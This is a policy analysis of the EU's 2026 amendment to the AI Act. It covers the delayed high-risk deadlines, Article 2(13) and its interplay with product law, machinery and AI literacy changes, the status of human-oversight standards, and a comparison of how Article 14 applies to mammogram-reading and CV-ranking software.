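In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act alongside its changes to the GDPR. The AI part passed much faster, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

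The legislators' main reason was that technical standards, national authorities and assessors were not ready. The shortage of assessors for medical devices partly supports this reason. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, argues that guidance and properly funded authorities would have solved the problem without leaving people unprotected for longer.

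EDRi also objects that the delay rewards firms for selling early, because systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but firms now have longer to use it. Under the regulation's preamble, selling one unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so an employer that bought the tool in 2029 apparently wouldn't have to assign a competent overseer either. Few software products stay unchanged for long, but smaller design changes don't end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

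Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit a duty in the Act if an EU product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems and duties affected, and Parliament or the Council can block these acts. The Commission can limit Article 14 and most other provider duties, but not Articles 26 and 27.

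The Act is close to a floor for EU product law, because product rules can replace its duties only if they protect people at least as well. Member states cannot replace the Act's provider duties with their own laws, however protective those laws are.

Article 2(13) requires the Commission to compare both the individual duty and the overall protection when it judges whether two laws protect people equally. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's life and to reduce user errors, so a second risk management process under the AI Act might add little. But medical device law has no express rule on automation bias or on letting a doctor reverse the software's output. The Commission could therefore limit parts of Article 9 for medical devices with some confidence, but limiting Article 14 should be much harder.

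It is unclear how much duplication there was to remove. The original Act already let manufacturers fit AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems, and according to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. But manufacturers can fairly object that they still have to pay lawyers to compare two texts, even if they file only one document.

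Machinery has been moved further, almost entirely out of the AI Act and into its own law. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list does not include Articles 26 and 27. If a metal press uses a camera that recognises hands, its maker will still have to provide for human oversight, but the workshop that buys it will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer. The workshop's duties will come from labour law, which member states may make stricter.

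EDRi calls this a carve-out for industry, since machinery law does not address bias, surveillance or the monitoring of workers. The objection is only partly right. Software that evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour is high-risk under Annex III, and the amendment does not seem to change that when the software is part of a machine. EDRi's concern about labels is stronger. The regulation excludes AI used only for convenience, optimisation or quality control from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That leaves manufacturers some scope to describe a system as an efficiency tool.

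The regulation also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had a "sufficient level" of knowledge about it. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened small firms. EDRi counts the change among the weakened safeguards. It may matter less than it appears, because Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, and even trained people can be misled by wrong advice. Until December 2027, however, Article 4 is the Act's main rule on the competence of deployers' staff.

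A smaller change, to Article 27, lets an organisation refer to its data protection assessment for any point that assessment already covers. EDRi accepts that this can avoid repetition but fears that some organisations will skip the points it doesn't cover, such as harms that arise from automation itself rather than from personal data.

### The standard and the guidelines

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. The draft that covers oversight, prEN 18229-1, also deals with logging and transparency. The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts by skipping the final vote on those that had passed an earlier one, and they hoped to finish by the end of 2026. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, the legislators still described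 the standards as late.

Delays in standards increase the demand for outside assessors. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, for all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

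Guidelines could fill part of the gap. The Commission already had to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and the 2026 regulation added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the topics they must cover. The text sets no deadline for either. Separate guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due by 1 August 2027.

National authorities can also give their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* that explains Article 14 based on the 2024 text. Such guides help firms prepare, but if agencies publish different readings, a uniform rule will mean different things in different countries, at least until the Commission or the Court settles the matter.

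Even a finished standard would probably not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Bisconti and Galisai would leave such thresholds to each sector, and simple arithmetic gives another reason to do so.

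Suppose a diagnostic tool flags 90 per cent of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who don't. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, two thirds of its alerts are correct. In a screening programme where one person in 200 has it, only about one alert in twelve is correct. The tool has the same error rates in both places, but doctors should accept most of its alerts in the clinic and reject most of them in the screening programme. A reviewer who accepted 60 per cent of alerts might be doing good work in the clinic but would be failing badly in the screening programme. In hiring, wrongful rejections stay hidden, so there may be no reliable count of errors to compare with a threshold.

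A general standard could still require logs of the time of each review and override, tests with planted cases, and a report of errors in both directions. The 2026 regulation moves toward this by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the Act and product law together, which may produce thresholds for medical devices. It is less clear who would set thresholds for hiring software, which has no product law of its own.

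### A mammogram reader and a CV ranker

Article 14 will apply both to software that marks possible tumours in mammograms and to software that ranks job applicants, but different people will check whether each complies.

| | Mammogram software | CV-ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Reason it is high-risk | It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
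| Check before sale | A notified body for medical devices | The provider itself |
| Other main rules | Medical device law, including clinical evidence | The GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and discrimination law |
| Article 27 assessment | Not required | Required only if the employer is a public body or provides public services |
| Supervision after sale | The national authority for medical devices | The national authority for AI, or in some cases the Commission's AI Office |
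| What states may add | Rules on medical practice, but none on the device | Better protection for workers |

A hospital does not need an Article 27 assessment for the mammogram software because the article covers only the uses in Annex III. A public hospital that used software to rank applicants for nursing jobs would need one. Medical device law partly makes up for this by requiring evidence that the device works on patients, but that evidence comes from the manufacturer and may include little about how one hospital organises its reviews.

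The manufacturer's assessor will check compliance with Article 14 as part of the ordinary medical device assessment. Assessors already working under medical device law may do this provisionally if they have shown their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They are still working through the backlog of older certificates. The procedure may change before it starts, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise medical device law would move these devices out of the Act's main rules. The EU has since done the same with machinery, a decision that EDRi had warned would set a precedent.

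For the CV-ranking tool, the provider checks its own compliance and declares that the tool meets the requirements. Under Annex III, outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems. A provider may conclude that a hiring tool poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. Most of the duties then no longer apply. The provider must still register the tool in a public database, but since July the public entry no longer has to give the provider's reasons or list the countries where it sells the tool. A tool that ranks people could not qualify for this exemption, because the Act treats profiling in these areas as high-risk.

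Supervision of the hiring tool depends on who makes it. If a company builds the tool on its own general-purpose model, or runs it as part of a very large online platform such as LinkedIn, the AI Office alone supervises the company. The national authority still supervises the employers that use the tool, unless they belong to the same company. This avoids a dispute like the one over Ireland's role under the GDPR, but any staff shortage at the AI Office would affect the whole Union. The 2026 regulation requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

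The outside check applies to the cancer-detection software, whose mistakes are easier to discover. Missed cancers usually come to light within a few years, whereas wrongful rejections of job applicants seldom do, so testing before sale matters more for the CV-ranking tool. The Act requires the provider to test that tool, but nobody outside the company has to repeat the test before it goes on sale.
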